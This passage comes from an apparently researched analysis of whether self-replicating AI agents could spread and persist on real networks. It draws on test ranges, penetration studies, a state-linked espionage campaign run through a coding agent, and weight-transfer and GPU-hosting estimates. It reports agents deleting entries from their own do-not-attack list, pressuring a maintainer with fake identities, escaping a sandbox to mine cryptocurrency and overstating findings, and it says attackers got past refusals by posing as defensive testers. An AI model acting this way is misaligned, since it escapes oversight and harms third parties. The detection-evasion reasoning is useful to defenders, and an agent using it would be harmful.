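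In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task and the success rate is 0.5^((t/h)^k). A k of one gives Ord's original rule, and with a k below one, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

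With k at 0.6, an agent does better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. On a task four times its 50% horizon, it succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 6%. On a task a tenth of that horizon, it succeeds 84% of the time instead of 93%. A replicating agent would therefore have a better chance of finishing a long attack but be less reliable at short, routine tasks.

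Zhao disputes this reading as well. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within every task. As tasks get longer, more of the agent's remaining successes come from the easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even though no single task becomes safer as it goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations because it shows how much the tasks differ.

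Zhao analysed repeated runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. The rate seemed to rise for the five leading models in METR's older data. The newer data were less clear, and when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. Even a clear rise could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs, rather than that the AI's errors accumulate. The analysis is a single-author preprint that rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. Neither side of the fragility debate can safely use METR's curves to show how errors build up during an attack.

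The time a task takes humans may be an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Ord's original rule, with a half-life of one hour, would predict a drop in success rate from 98% to 71% over that range.

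Horizons have grown quickly despite these disagreements. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of the model's limit.

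Converting that figure into horizons at higher reliability adds more uncertainty. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the half-life model implies an 80% horizon of about four hours, while Hamilton's curve implies less than two. At 99% reliability, the half-life model gives about ten minutes and Hamilton's curve less than one minute. Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, because another curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives a value twenty times longer.

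The estimates also change when METR changes its methods. In January, a larger set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some of these tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

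Much of a break-in resembles the tasks that models do well, because a command either gives access or it doesn't. Judging whether someone is monitoring a machine, or whether an attack is worth the risk, is more like the tasks they do badly.

Real work may also be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. Research differs from hacking, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can work dependably for 12 hours on an unfamiliar network.

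### Failure over weeks

An agent that runs for weeks faces problems that may not appear in a single attempt. Its context fills up, so it can lose earlier information, repeat old mistakes or stop following its goal.

The week-long Toronto runs offer some evidence on the first two problems, which the researchers designed their harness to counter. The harness stores important findings outside the model. It also limits the number of steps in each stage of an attack. An agent that runs out of steps while trying to break in has to choose another target.

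As a result, the week of activity was a long series of short jobs connected by stored notes, and the worm did not need to follow one line of reasoning for seven days. Its spread slowed during the week, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the shrinking number of machines that were easy to infect. They do not report that older copies became less competent. The runs do not show that an agent could manage work that is harder to divide, such as keeping itself funded or planning a campaign against a well-defended company.

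Copying can also limit the damage from a confused agent. In Palisade's chain across four countries, each new agent started with the original prompt and an empty context, so it did not inherit its parent's confusion. The compounding formula therefore applies to each round of copying, not to the whole history of the population. A population can last for months even if no copy stays coherent for more than a day, as long as each copy produces at least one successor on average before it fails.

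Goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent is trying to do, could help or hinder the spread. A copy that stops trying to replicate leaves no successors, so the copies that remain are those that still replicate. But drift can also remove restrictions. The Toronto worm's code included a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. At various points, the agent found the list and deleted the address it planned to attack. The outer containment blocked these attacks, but without it the change would have given the worm more machines to infect.

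Drift is a bigger problem for an agent that has to pursue a complicated aim. Policy researchers who study highly autonomous cyber agents think that early versions are unlikely to escape control, partly because they would have to stay focused on their own objectives while people tried to tamper with them or shut them down. This argument is stronger against a coordinated catastrophe than against an agent simply persisting.

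There is little direct evidence about drift over several weeks. Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agents recover. Such tests could show whether an agent becomes more error-prone the longer it works.

### Mistakes that cost the agent a copy

Retries help only if the agent survives its failures. A malformed command may waste ten minutes, but an agent that sets off an alarm or crashes the machine it runs on can lose that copy of itself.

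In a simple model, a share q of replication attempts produce a new copy, and a share d lead to the loss of the copy making the attempt. The remaining attempts only waste time. If targets are plentiful and nothing else removes copies, each copy produces q/d new ones on average before it is lost, so the population grows if q is larger than d.

In the Toronto runs, about 30% of attempts produced a new copy (34% × 88%). If 10% of attempts led to the loss of a copy, each copy would produce an average of three new ones before it was lost. If 40% did, each would produce only 0.75, and the population would shrink. The agent with the 8% success rate could likewise still spread if fewer than 8% of its attempts led to the loss of a copy. Defenders of the fragility objection therefore need to show that failures are common and that they often lead to the loss of a copy.

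Retries help less when a failed attempt can lose the copy. An agent with an 8% success rate and no risk of loss will almost certainly succeed if it keeps trying. If each attempt also carries a 5% risk of losing the copy, the agent's chance of succeeding before that happens is only about 61%, however many attempts it is prepared to make. Retrying can overcome compounding errors, but it also compounds the risk of loss, which reaches 40% over ten attempts.

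Current tests provide little evidence of how large d would be, because mistakes in them have unusually mild consequences. The Toronto network had no active defences, so a failed attack usually only delayed the worm. METR's tasks have a similar limitation. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing".

Some of the Toronto failures would probably have had worse consequences for the agent outside the laboratory. When an attack left a service unresponsive in the laboratory, the main effect was that the next copy had a harder target. In a company, a customer or employee who relied on that service might report the fault, and the person sent to repair it could find the intruder.

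## How agents perform in real and defended networks

The Toronto and Palisade test networks were easier to attack than most company networks. They lacked five conditions that should make an agent less successful or more likely to lose copies.

- Most machines on a real network have no easy weakness. The Toronto worm made about 66 attempts per run, all on vulnerable machines. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable and the worm had spread its attempts evenly, about seven of them would have had any chance of working. At a 34% success rate, it would have taken about two machines in a week instead of 23.
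- Many companies divide their networks into segments and restrict the traffic between them. An agent can attack only the machines it can reach, so if it fails on the one machine that links two segments, it may spread no further.
- Endpoint detection software runs on individual machines and looks for suspicious programs and behaviour. It can block an attack, which lowers the agent's success rate, or raise an alarm that leads someone to the copy.
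- Active defenders investigate alarms, disconnect machines and replace stolen passwords. They make failed attempts more costly for the agent and can take back machines it already controls.
- The software on a real network keeps changing. Updates close weaknesses, and passwords that the agent has collected stop working. Change can also help the agent, because new software brings new flaws.

None of the tests below combines all five conditions, but several include one or two. Attacks on real organisations provide some further evidence.

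### Simulated networks without defenders

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from initial scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

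AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If one failed step ended an attempt, cutting the failure rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6% would be enough to go from three successes to six.

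These ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agents started with access to the network. AISI also did not penalise actions that would have triggered alarms. The results show that a model can carry out a long attack when nobody interferes, but not how often a self-replicating agent would lose copies of itself.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) examined how much the harness contributes to such results. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 with two harnesses. With the better of the earlier harnesses, which let the model write its own commands, the model reached a key machine or data store in 3 of the 40 networks. With their own harness, Incalmo, it did so in 37.

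With the earlier harness, models spent much of their effort on irrelevant tasks and often got the relevant ones wrong. Incalmo limits the model to choosing among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, which conventional programs then carry out. When Singer and colleagues removed the broad tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. When they kept the tasks but had a language model carry out all of them, it failed on all three networks they tried. The score of 37 therefore reflects a model using reliable attack software that people had written for it.

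The measure of success was also generous, because a network counted as a success if the agent reached one key target in at least one of five attempts. The agent reached one in all five attempts in 28 networks, but it reached all the key targets in only nine networks.

The three networks on which Incalmo failed offer some evidence that segmentation can hinder an agent. Each required scans from both inside and outside the network, and the model did not seem to account for the two scans giving different results. But segmentation did not stop Incalmo from moving from the public web servers to the databases behind them in a network modelled on the Equifax breach. Singer and colleagues' tests included no defenders and only publicly known flaws.

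### A live university network

The most realistic comparison between agents and people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 segments. Everyone started with a student's account. The university scanned for weaknesses every month, set deadlines for fixing them, and required intrusion detection and endpoint software on its more sensitive systems.

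The researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, came second overall when it used a mixture of models, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them valid. A version that used only GPT-5 also reported 11, but only six were valid, and it scored higher than five of the professionals. The scoring rewarded technically difficult findings over easy ones, whereas a worm would do best by looking for easy targets. The scores are therefore a better guide to skill than to how fast a worm would spread.

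Incalmo also took part and found nothing. It stalled while scouting the network because its fixed sequence of tasks did not suit the environment. One run on one network is weak evidence, but the drop from 37 successes in 40 to no findings suggests that a harness can fail on networks its developers did not anticipate. When a harness passes on its developers' solutions to every copy, as the Toronto harness did, it also passes on their assumptions about what networks look like.

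The Toronto worm usually identified the weakness but often failed to exploit it, whereas ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising weaknesses. Finding the right weakness is easier on a network where every machine has one. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four weaknesses that it had missed and people had found. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had the technical skill but had overlooked the signs.

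ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals did. In one case it reported that a default password worked because the server returned a message that normally signals success, but the server had only sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Working without a graphical interface helped it once, when it got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers would not open its web page.

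The study can't show whether the university's defences would have stopped any of the agents, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would have blocked if the agents had been unauthorised. The need for these approvals suggests that at least some of the activity was visible.

The ten professionals found 49 different valid weaknesses, or about one for every 160 machines, which gives a rough idea of how common weak machines are. The true density could be much higher, because each person worked for only about ten hours and one weakness may affect several machines, but it is probably still far below the density in Toronto. All ten still found at least one weakness that gave them system or administrator access, on a network that its owners patched regularly.

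### A hardened network without a security team

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for corporate, management and research accounts. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The network encrypted or signed its internal traffic, reserved a machine for administrators and ran automated endpoint protection. The agents had to gain administrator control of the research systems without being given a login.

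AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run was cut short by an unrelated fault. The models tested hypotheses about unfamiliar systems and built or repaired their own tools. These results make it hard to argue that agents succeed only because researchers plant weaknesses for them.

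The network was still easier to attack than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore only partly covered segmentation, one of the missing conditions. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates.

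Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But it was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems of the kind that accumulate in most organisations. Old systems often give an attacker an easier way in, while cloud services and their security tools could make the attack harder or easier.

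Twenty-three successes on one network are also weaker evidence than 23 successes on different networks would be, because METR's repeated runs of a task mostly ended the same way. The Astra models may be able to defeat most networks of this kind, or they may have found a route that exists in few other networks.

In Zero Energy, the endpoint software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alarms or responded to the attack. Haigh said that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have had time to act, because the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If, for illustration, a team had a 5% chance of finding and removing an intruder in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would finish undisturbed about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11% of the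 time. A faster agent is therefore more likely to finish before it is removed, even if it is no better at hiding.

Zero Energy also didn't test replication, because the agent only had to gain control of a particular set of systems, not install a working copy of itself there. The weights of the Astra models are not public, and AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. The results are better evidence of what a future open-weight model might be able to do than of what any agent that could host itself today can do.

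### Attacks on real targets

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

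Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the practical work. People chose the targets, built the harness and approved the main decisions, such as whether to exploit a weakness, use stolen passwords or take data. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says there were perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and developing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

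The hackers did only a small share of the work, but they had to check Claude's claims because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False beliefs may be a smaller obstacle for an agent whose only goal is to replicate. A spy needs to know whether a document is valuable, which is difficult to check automatically, but a replicating agent can check a password by using it and a new copy by sending it a query. False beliefs would still waste the agent's time and could lead it to make noisy attempts that had no chance of working, but it could recognize most of these failures without human help.

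The group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing and splitting it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because it went on for so long. Over ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It does not mention any target noticing the attack first. The case supports Rob T. Lee's point that suppliers of commercial models can monitor attackers and cut them off.

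Anthropic's account relies on the company's own records of how the group used Claude. It doesn't show how many intrusions failed because of the targets' defences and how many because of Claude's mistakes. Even so, the campaign is evidence that an agent can get into some well-resourced organisations with occasional human help, although most of the targets withstood the attack.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 was one of several that year in which agents acted against outsiders during tests. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

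In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Separately, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. This is a good example of detection followed by removal, but conditions favoured the defenders. AISI owned the machines, knew that agents were running on them and could shut them all down.

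The incident also showed that shutting down a copy of an agent may not remove what it has set up elsewhere. One agent had left public messages, accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

The 19 actions show that an agent with a difficult task may look for targets its operators never intended, including people. They don't measure how often replication would succeed, because none of the agents was trying to spread.

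### Which defences have faced an agent

AISI has also tested monitoring by running agents in a copy of the cloud research platform it uses every day. The copy had the same detection systems as the original, and the agents had the access of an ordinary researcher. One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps, for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials.

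The result supports only part of the detectability objection. Some agents leave traces that current security products can detect, but buying a product does not guarantee that it will detect them. The exercise did not test whether a security team would have acted on the alarms in time, or how the agents would have behaved if detection had had consequences for them.

Of the defences in this section, automated endpoint protection has faced the strongest agents, and it failed to stop them in Zero Energy. Human review stopped one attempt to plant malicious code, and a supplier's monitoring ended one espionage campaign after several intrusions had succeeded. Each result comes from a single network or incident, so none gives a reliable estimate of how often the defence would work.

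Several other defences are plausible but largely untested against agents. Haigh recommends fixing weaknesses within hours, disconnecting services that don't need internet access, isolating compromised machines and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. These measures should help, because an agent can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed or attack a machine it can't reach. But none of the tests compared the same agent on the same network with and without one of these measures, so they don't show how much difference each one makes.

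The largest gap in the evidence is how agents perform against people trying to find and remove them. AISI said after the Mythos Preview tests that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy does not yet include either. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments now probably need such defenders, because agents have outgrown the simpler tests. They add that tests with defenders are much more expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that loses to an expert team might still succeed against a company with one overworked administrator.

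### Whether weak machines are enough

Real networks are harder to attack than most test networks, as practitioners say, but an agent that only needs somewhere to run can look for the weakest machines. The university results suggest that weak machines exist even in a fairly well-maintained network, and there are probably many more among devices that nobody maintains.

The agent still has to tell weak machines from strong ones, and when weak machines are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of its attacks are on strong machines. Suppose one machine in 200 is weak, and the agent has a 30% chance of copying itself onto a weak machine it attacks. If it attacks every weak machine and no strong ones, 30% of its attacks produce a copy. If it also mistakes 5% of the strong machines for weak ones, it attacks about ten strong machines for every weak one, and fewer than 3% of its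 attacks produce a copy.

If only attacks put copies at risk, the population in the first case grows as long as fewer than 30% of attacks lead to the loss of a copy. In the second case, the limit is below 3%. So an error rate that hardly mattered in Toronto could stop the spread on a network where few machines are vulnerable.

Whether the agent stays below that limit depends on where it looks for targets. On a company network with endpoint software and a responsive security team, one failed attack in thirty could plausibly lead defenders to the copy that launched it. The risk per attack could be much lower among household devices, whose owners rarely see a failed login, but an agent that hosts its own model would still have to find enough computing power on those devices.

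## Whether the model's size gives the agent away

An agent that hosts its own model has to transfer a large file to each new machine and then use that machine's GPU for as long as the copy runs. Critics expect the transfer or the GPU use to expose it. Defenders have only minutes or hours to catch the transfer, but they can detect the GPU use on any day the copy is running.

### How large the file is

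The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Anyone can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. The table shows how long that file and three larger ones would take to send at 20 megabits per second (a modest home upload speed), 100 megabits per second and one gigabit per second.

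| Model | Size | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters, 4 bits | 61 GB | 7 hours | 81 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters, 8 bits | 122 GB | 14 hours | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 4.6 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

The 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade tests took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly 8 bits per parameter. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, but in most runs the attacking and target systems were containers (isolated environments) on the same server, so the weights never crossed an ordinary network connection. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would have taken more than two and a half hours. The chain across four countries did use real connections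 and averaged 54 minutes per hop, but it copied the smaller 27-billion-parameter model.

A large model can make an agent more fragile as well as easier to detect, because larger files seem to fail to transfer more often. Agents that had found the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model moved them to the target in all 27 attempts. With the 122-billion-parameter model, they succeeded in 47 of 85 attempts over the three hops. Timeouts were a common cause of failed transfers, but the two models ran in different harnesses, so size may explain only part of the gap.

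### Comparison with ordinary traffic

A two-hour film streamed at 15 megabits per second, a common rate for 4K video, also comes to 13.5 gigabytes, and some video games take up more than 100 gigabytes. If a company's 200 laptops each back up five gigabytes a night, its network carries 1,000 gigabytes of backups. The smallest model in the table would add about 1% to that total, the 61-gigabyte model would add about 6%, and the largest would double it.

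Total traffic volume is therefore a poor way to detect small models. Defenders learn more from which machines are exchanging the data. An office computer that sends 61 gigabytes to a colleague's computer is unusual, even if the backup server receives far more every night. Households download much more than they upload, so if someone is monitoring the traffic, a home computer that sends the weights is easier to notice than one that receives them.

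Large model files are normal on machines that run AI models, so one more download would hardly attract attention. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a scan, done with the internet-mapping company Censys, of servers left open to the internet that run Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. The servers held an average of three models each in March and four by the autumn, and a few held 20 or more.

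### Where size helps defenders

A model's size helps defenders most when someone tries to take a frontier model out of a guarded data centre. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Its security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company called these limits preliminary. It expects eventually to set them so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught.

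*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such a limit works against any method of attack, because nobody can steal more than ten gigabytes if only ten gigabytes can leave. But the limit also has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. If a developer sends ten million answers a day of five kilobytes each, it has to let out 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use that whole allowance would need only 20 days to remove a 1,000-gigabyte model.

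Text compresses much better than weights, so the developer could compress the model's answers and lower the limit. At five gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days. The paper also suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

These limits protect only weights that are still secret, and they protect large models better than small ones. At five gigabytes a day, copying out a 13.5-gigabyte model would take less than three days.

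An agent would also be conspicuous if it sent its model to every machine it hijacked. The Toronto worm launched about 20 copies per network in a week. Sending the 61-gigabyte model with each copy would have moved about 1,200 gigabytes, and sending the largest model in the table would have moved about 20,000. But most office computers could not run either model, so the agent would gain nothing by sending it to them. The worm was designed to put the model only on machines with a suitable GPU and to run dependent copies everywhere else. Jamieson O'Reilly's image of 100 gigabytes crossing the network for every hacked machine therefore fits an agent that sends its model mostly to machines that cannot run it.

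The objection is also weaker for models that anyone can download. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of copying them from the attacking machine. Air and colleagues had not suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. The new machine still receives the whole file, but from a site that AI developers use every day. But this method depends on that site and on the new machine being able to reach it, and many company servers have no open connection to the internet.

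### Memory, load and cost

After the file arrives, the weights must fit in GPU memory, with room left for the text the model is working on. Palisade ran the 122-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, which left about 40 gigabytes for that text. A 1,000-gigabyte model would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Jeff Watkins remarked that a system like Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present. That is plausible for models of this size, because few machines outside large data centres could host them.

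A model with 27 billion parameters needs far less hardware. Palisade ran one on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, and a 4-bit version would fit on a high-end gaming card. Air and colleagues say their result is within reach of consumer hardware because the model is below 40 billion parameters, the limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for such cards. But they did not test the agent on a consumer card, and rounding the weights to fit one could make the agent less reliable.

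The model always occupies memory, but the GPU is heavily used only while the model is producing text. An agent spends part of its time waiting for scans and other commands to finish. If dependent copies use the same model, their requests fill these gaps. In the Toronto runs, 30 GPUs served 15 networks that each ended the week with about 20 copies, or roughly ten copies per GPU.

Whether the owner notices the agent depends largely on how busy the GPU already was. If it was busy, the agent's model may not fit, or the owner's own work may slow down or crash, which gives someone a reason to investigate. On an idle GPU, the agent disrupts no one's work. Monitoring software would record the change in GPU use, but only if someone were running it.

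A cloud bill can expose an agent that uses a stolen account to start new machines. By Air and colleagues' figures, an A100 costs $1–2 an hour to rent and two H100s cost $5–8, so the agent would add about $720–1,440 to the monthly bill for each A100, or $3,600–5,760 for each pair of H100s. An agent that hijacked a machine its owner was already renting by the hour would add nothing. On hardware the owner has bought, the extra cost is electricity. An A100 draws at most about 400 watts, or less than ten kilowatt-hours a day, which is too little to notice in most companies' electricity bills.

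### How many machines could host a copy

Guan and colleagues point out that the two classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years. But an agent can use only the GPUs in machines it can reach and break into, and Air and colleagues think only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable ones.

The Ollama scan offers a rough check. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries, but saw 36% of them only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, and about 5,000 combined high capability with 87% average uptime. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article, reports a single search in April 2026 that found just over 25,000 exposed servers, close to the size of the persistent core. The same search found 1,139 in September 2025. The article attributes only part of the increase to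 a better search engine.

Many of these servers would be unsuitable. The scan did not measure their GPUs, but the models on them suggest modest hardware. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the servers, and smaller sizes were nearly as common. Of the compressed formats, 72% were 4-bit. An open Ollama server also lets strangers send it queries, but that does not give them control of the machine.

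If one in ten of the 23,000 persistent servers could run a 27-billion-parameter model and had an exploitable weakness, about 2,300 would be suitable. Starting from the number of chips gives a similar result. Two million GPUs at eight to a server would fill 250,000 servers, and if 1% of those were reachable and weakly protected, 2,500 would be suitable. Both percentages are guesses, so the agreement means little, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. Neither estimate includes GPU machines inside company networks that an agent could reach after a first break-in, or groups of cheap devices such as the television boxes in Anthropic's experiment.

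Supervision of these machines is uneven. In one of SentinelLABS' classifications, large cloud platforms held 32% of the exposed servers, and home and telecom networks held another 32%. Depending on the method, SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of between 16% and 19% of the servers. A cloud company can switch off a machine on its platform, but often only the owner can switch off a computer in someone's home. An owner who has left a model server open to the internet is probably not checking its GPU every day. Organisations with large GPU clusters usually schedule their use closely because the hardware is expensive, so an unexplained job there is more likely to interfere with someone else's work.

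An agent can also use an exposed server without hijacking it. A dependent copy could send its queries there, and the owner would pay for the computing. But most of these servers run models smaller than any that completed Palisade's test, so the copy would probably make many mistakes.

### Illicit mining as a comparison

Criminals have stolen computing power for years to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning it by doing large amounts of calculation. AI agents may have begun to do this too. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

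Owners typically discover miners because a machine becomes slow or hot, a cloud bill jumps, or security software recognises the mining program or its connection to a mining pool, a service that divides the work among many computers. A miner makes money only while it runs, so illicit mining would be unprofitable if owners usually found miners at once. It has continued for years, which suggests that heavy, unauthorised computing can go unnoticed long enough to make a profit.

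How long miners last is harder to establish. Any average covers only the miners that someone found, so it could be too low if the undiscovered ones last longest. Without a count of the undiscovered miners, the comparison between miners and agents supports the claim that some stolen computing goes unnoticed, but it doesn't show how quickly agents would be removed.

In some respects a cryptocurrency miner is easier to find than an agent. A miner earns more when it uses more computing power, so it tends to use all it can get, while an agent's demand rises and falls. Most miners also have to stay in contact with a mining pool, and defenders can look for connections to known pools. A copy of an agent that hosts its own model doesn't need to contact an outside server to run it.

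Other differences make agents easier to find than miners. Mining programs are small, and many need only an ordinary processor, so they can run on almost any computer without a large download or a scarce GPU. A miner can also run unobtrusively on one machine, whereas a replicating agent has to keep attacking others. Its victims may complain to the owner of the machine it runs on, even if the owner hasn't noticed the agent.

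### What smaller models change

In 2026, a model's size did not reliably predict how well it could replicate. In the Palisade tests, the newer of two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models broke in more than twice as often as the older one, so a large improvement required no extra memory. The model that copied itself best was also the smallest, although differences between the harnesses may partly explain this.

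The 27-billion-parameter model needs less than a quarter of the memory of the 122-billion-parameter model at the same precision, but nearly three times as much calculation, because it uses all of its parameters for each piece of text while the larger model uses only about ten billion. An agent built on the smaller model would be easier to transfer and would fit on more machines, but each GPU would have to do more calculation to produce the same amount of text.

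Small open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on some tasks than on others. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model was at least a year behind on break-ins, because it succeeded less often than Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025). It looked much closer on the whole task, where it did better than Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and as well as GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

That second comparison favors the small model, because it only had to move its own weights, while the Claude and GPT agents had to move the 119-gigabyte file. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still succeeded more than twice as often. An agent small enough to move easily was therefore well behind the best model available at the time.

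But an agent does not need the best model to keep its reproduction number above one. If small models keep improving, one that is good enough may eventually fit in a file no larger than a film, and the objection about size would then apply only to agents that need frontier abilities. Defenders could slow this down by using stronger models to find and fix weaknesses first. Small models would then have to improve just to succeed as often as before, and whether they could would depend on how quickly owners apply the fixes.

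### How scarce GPUs limit independent copies

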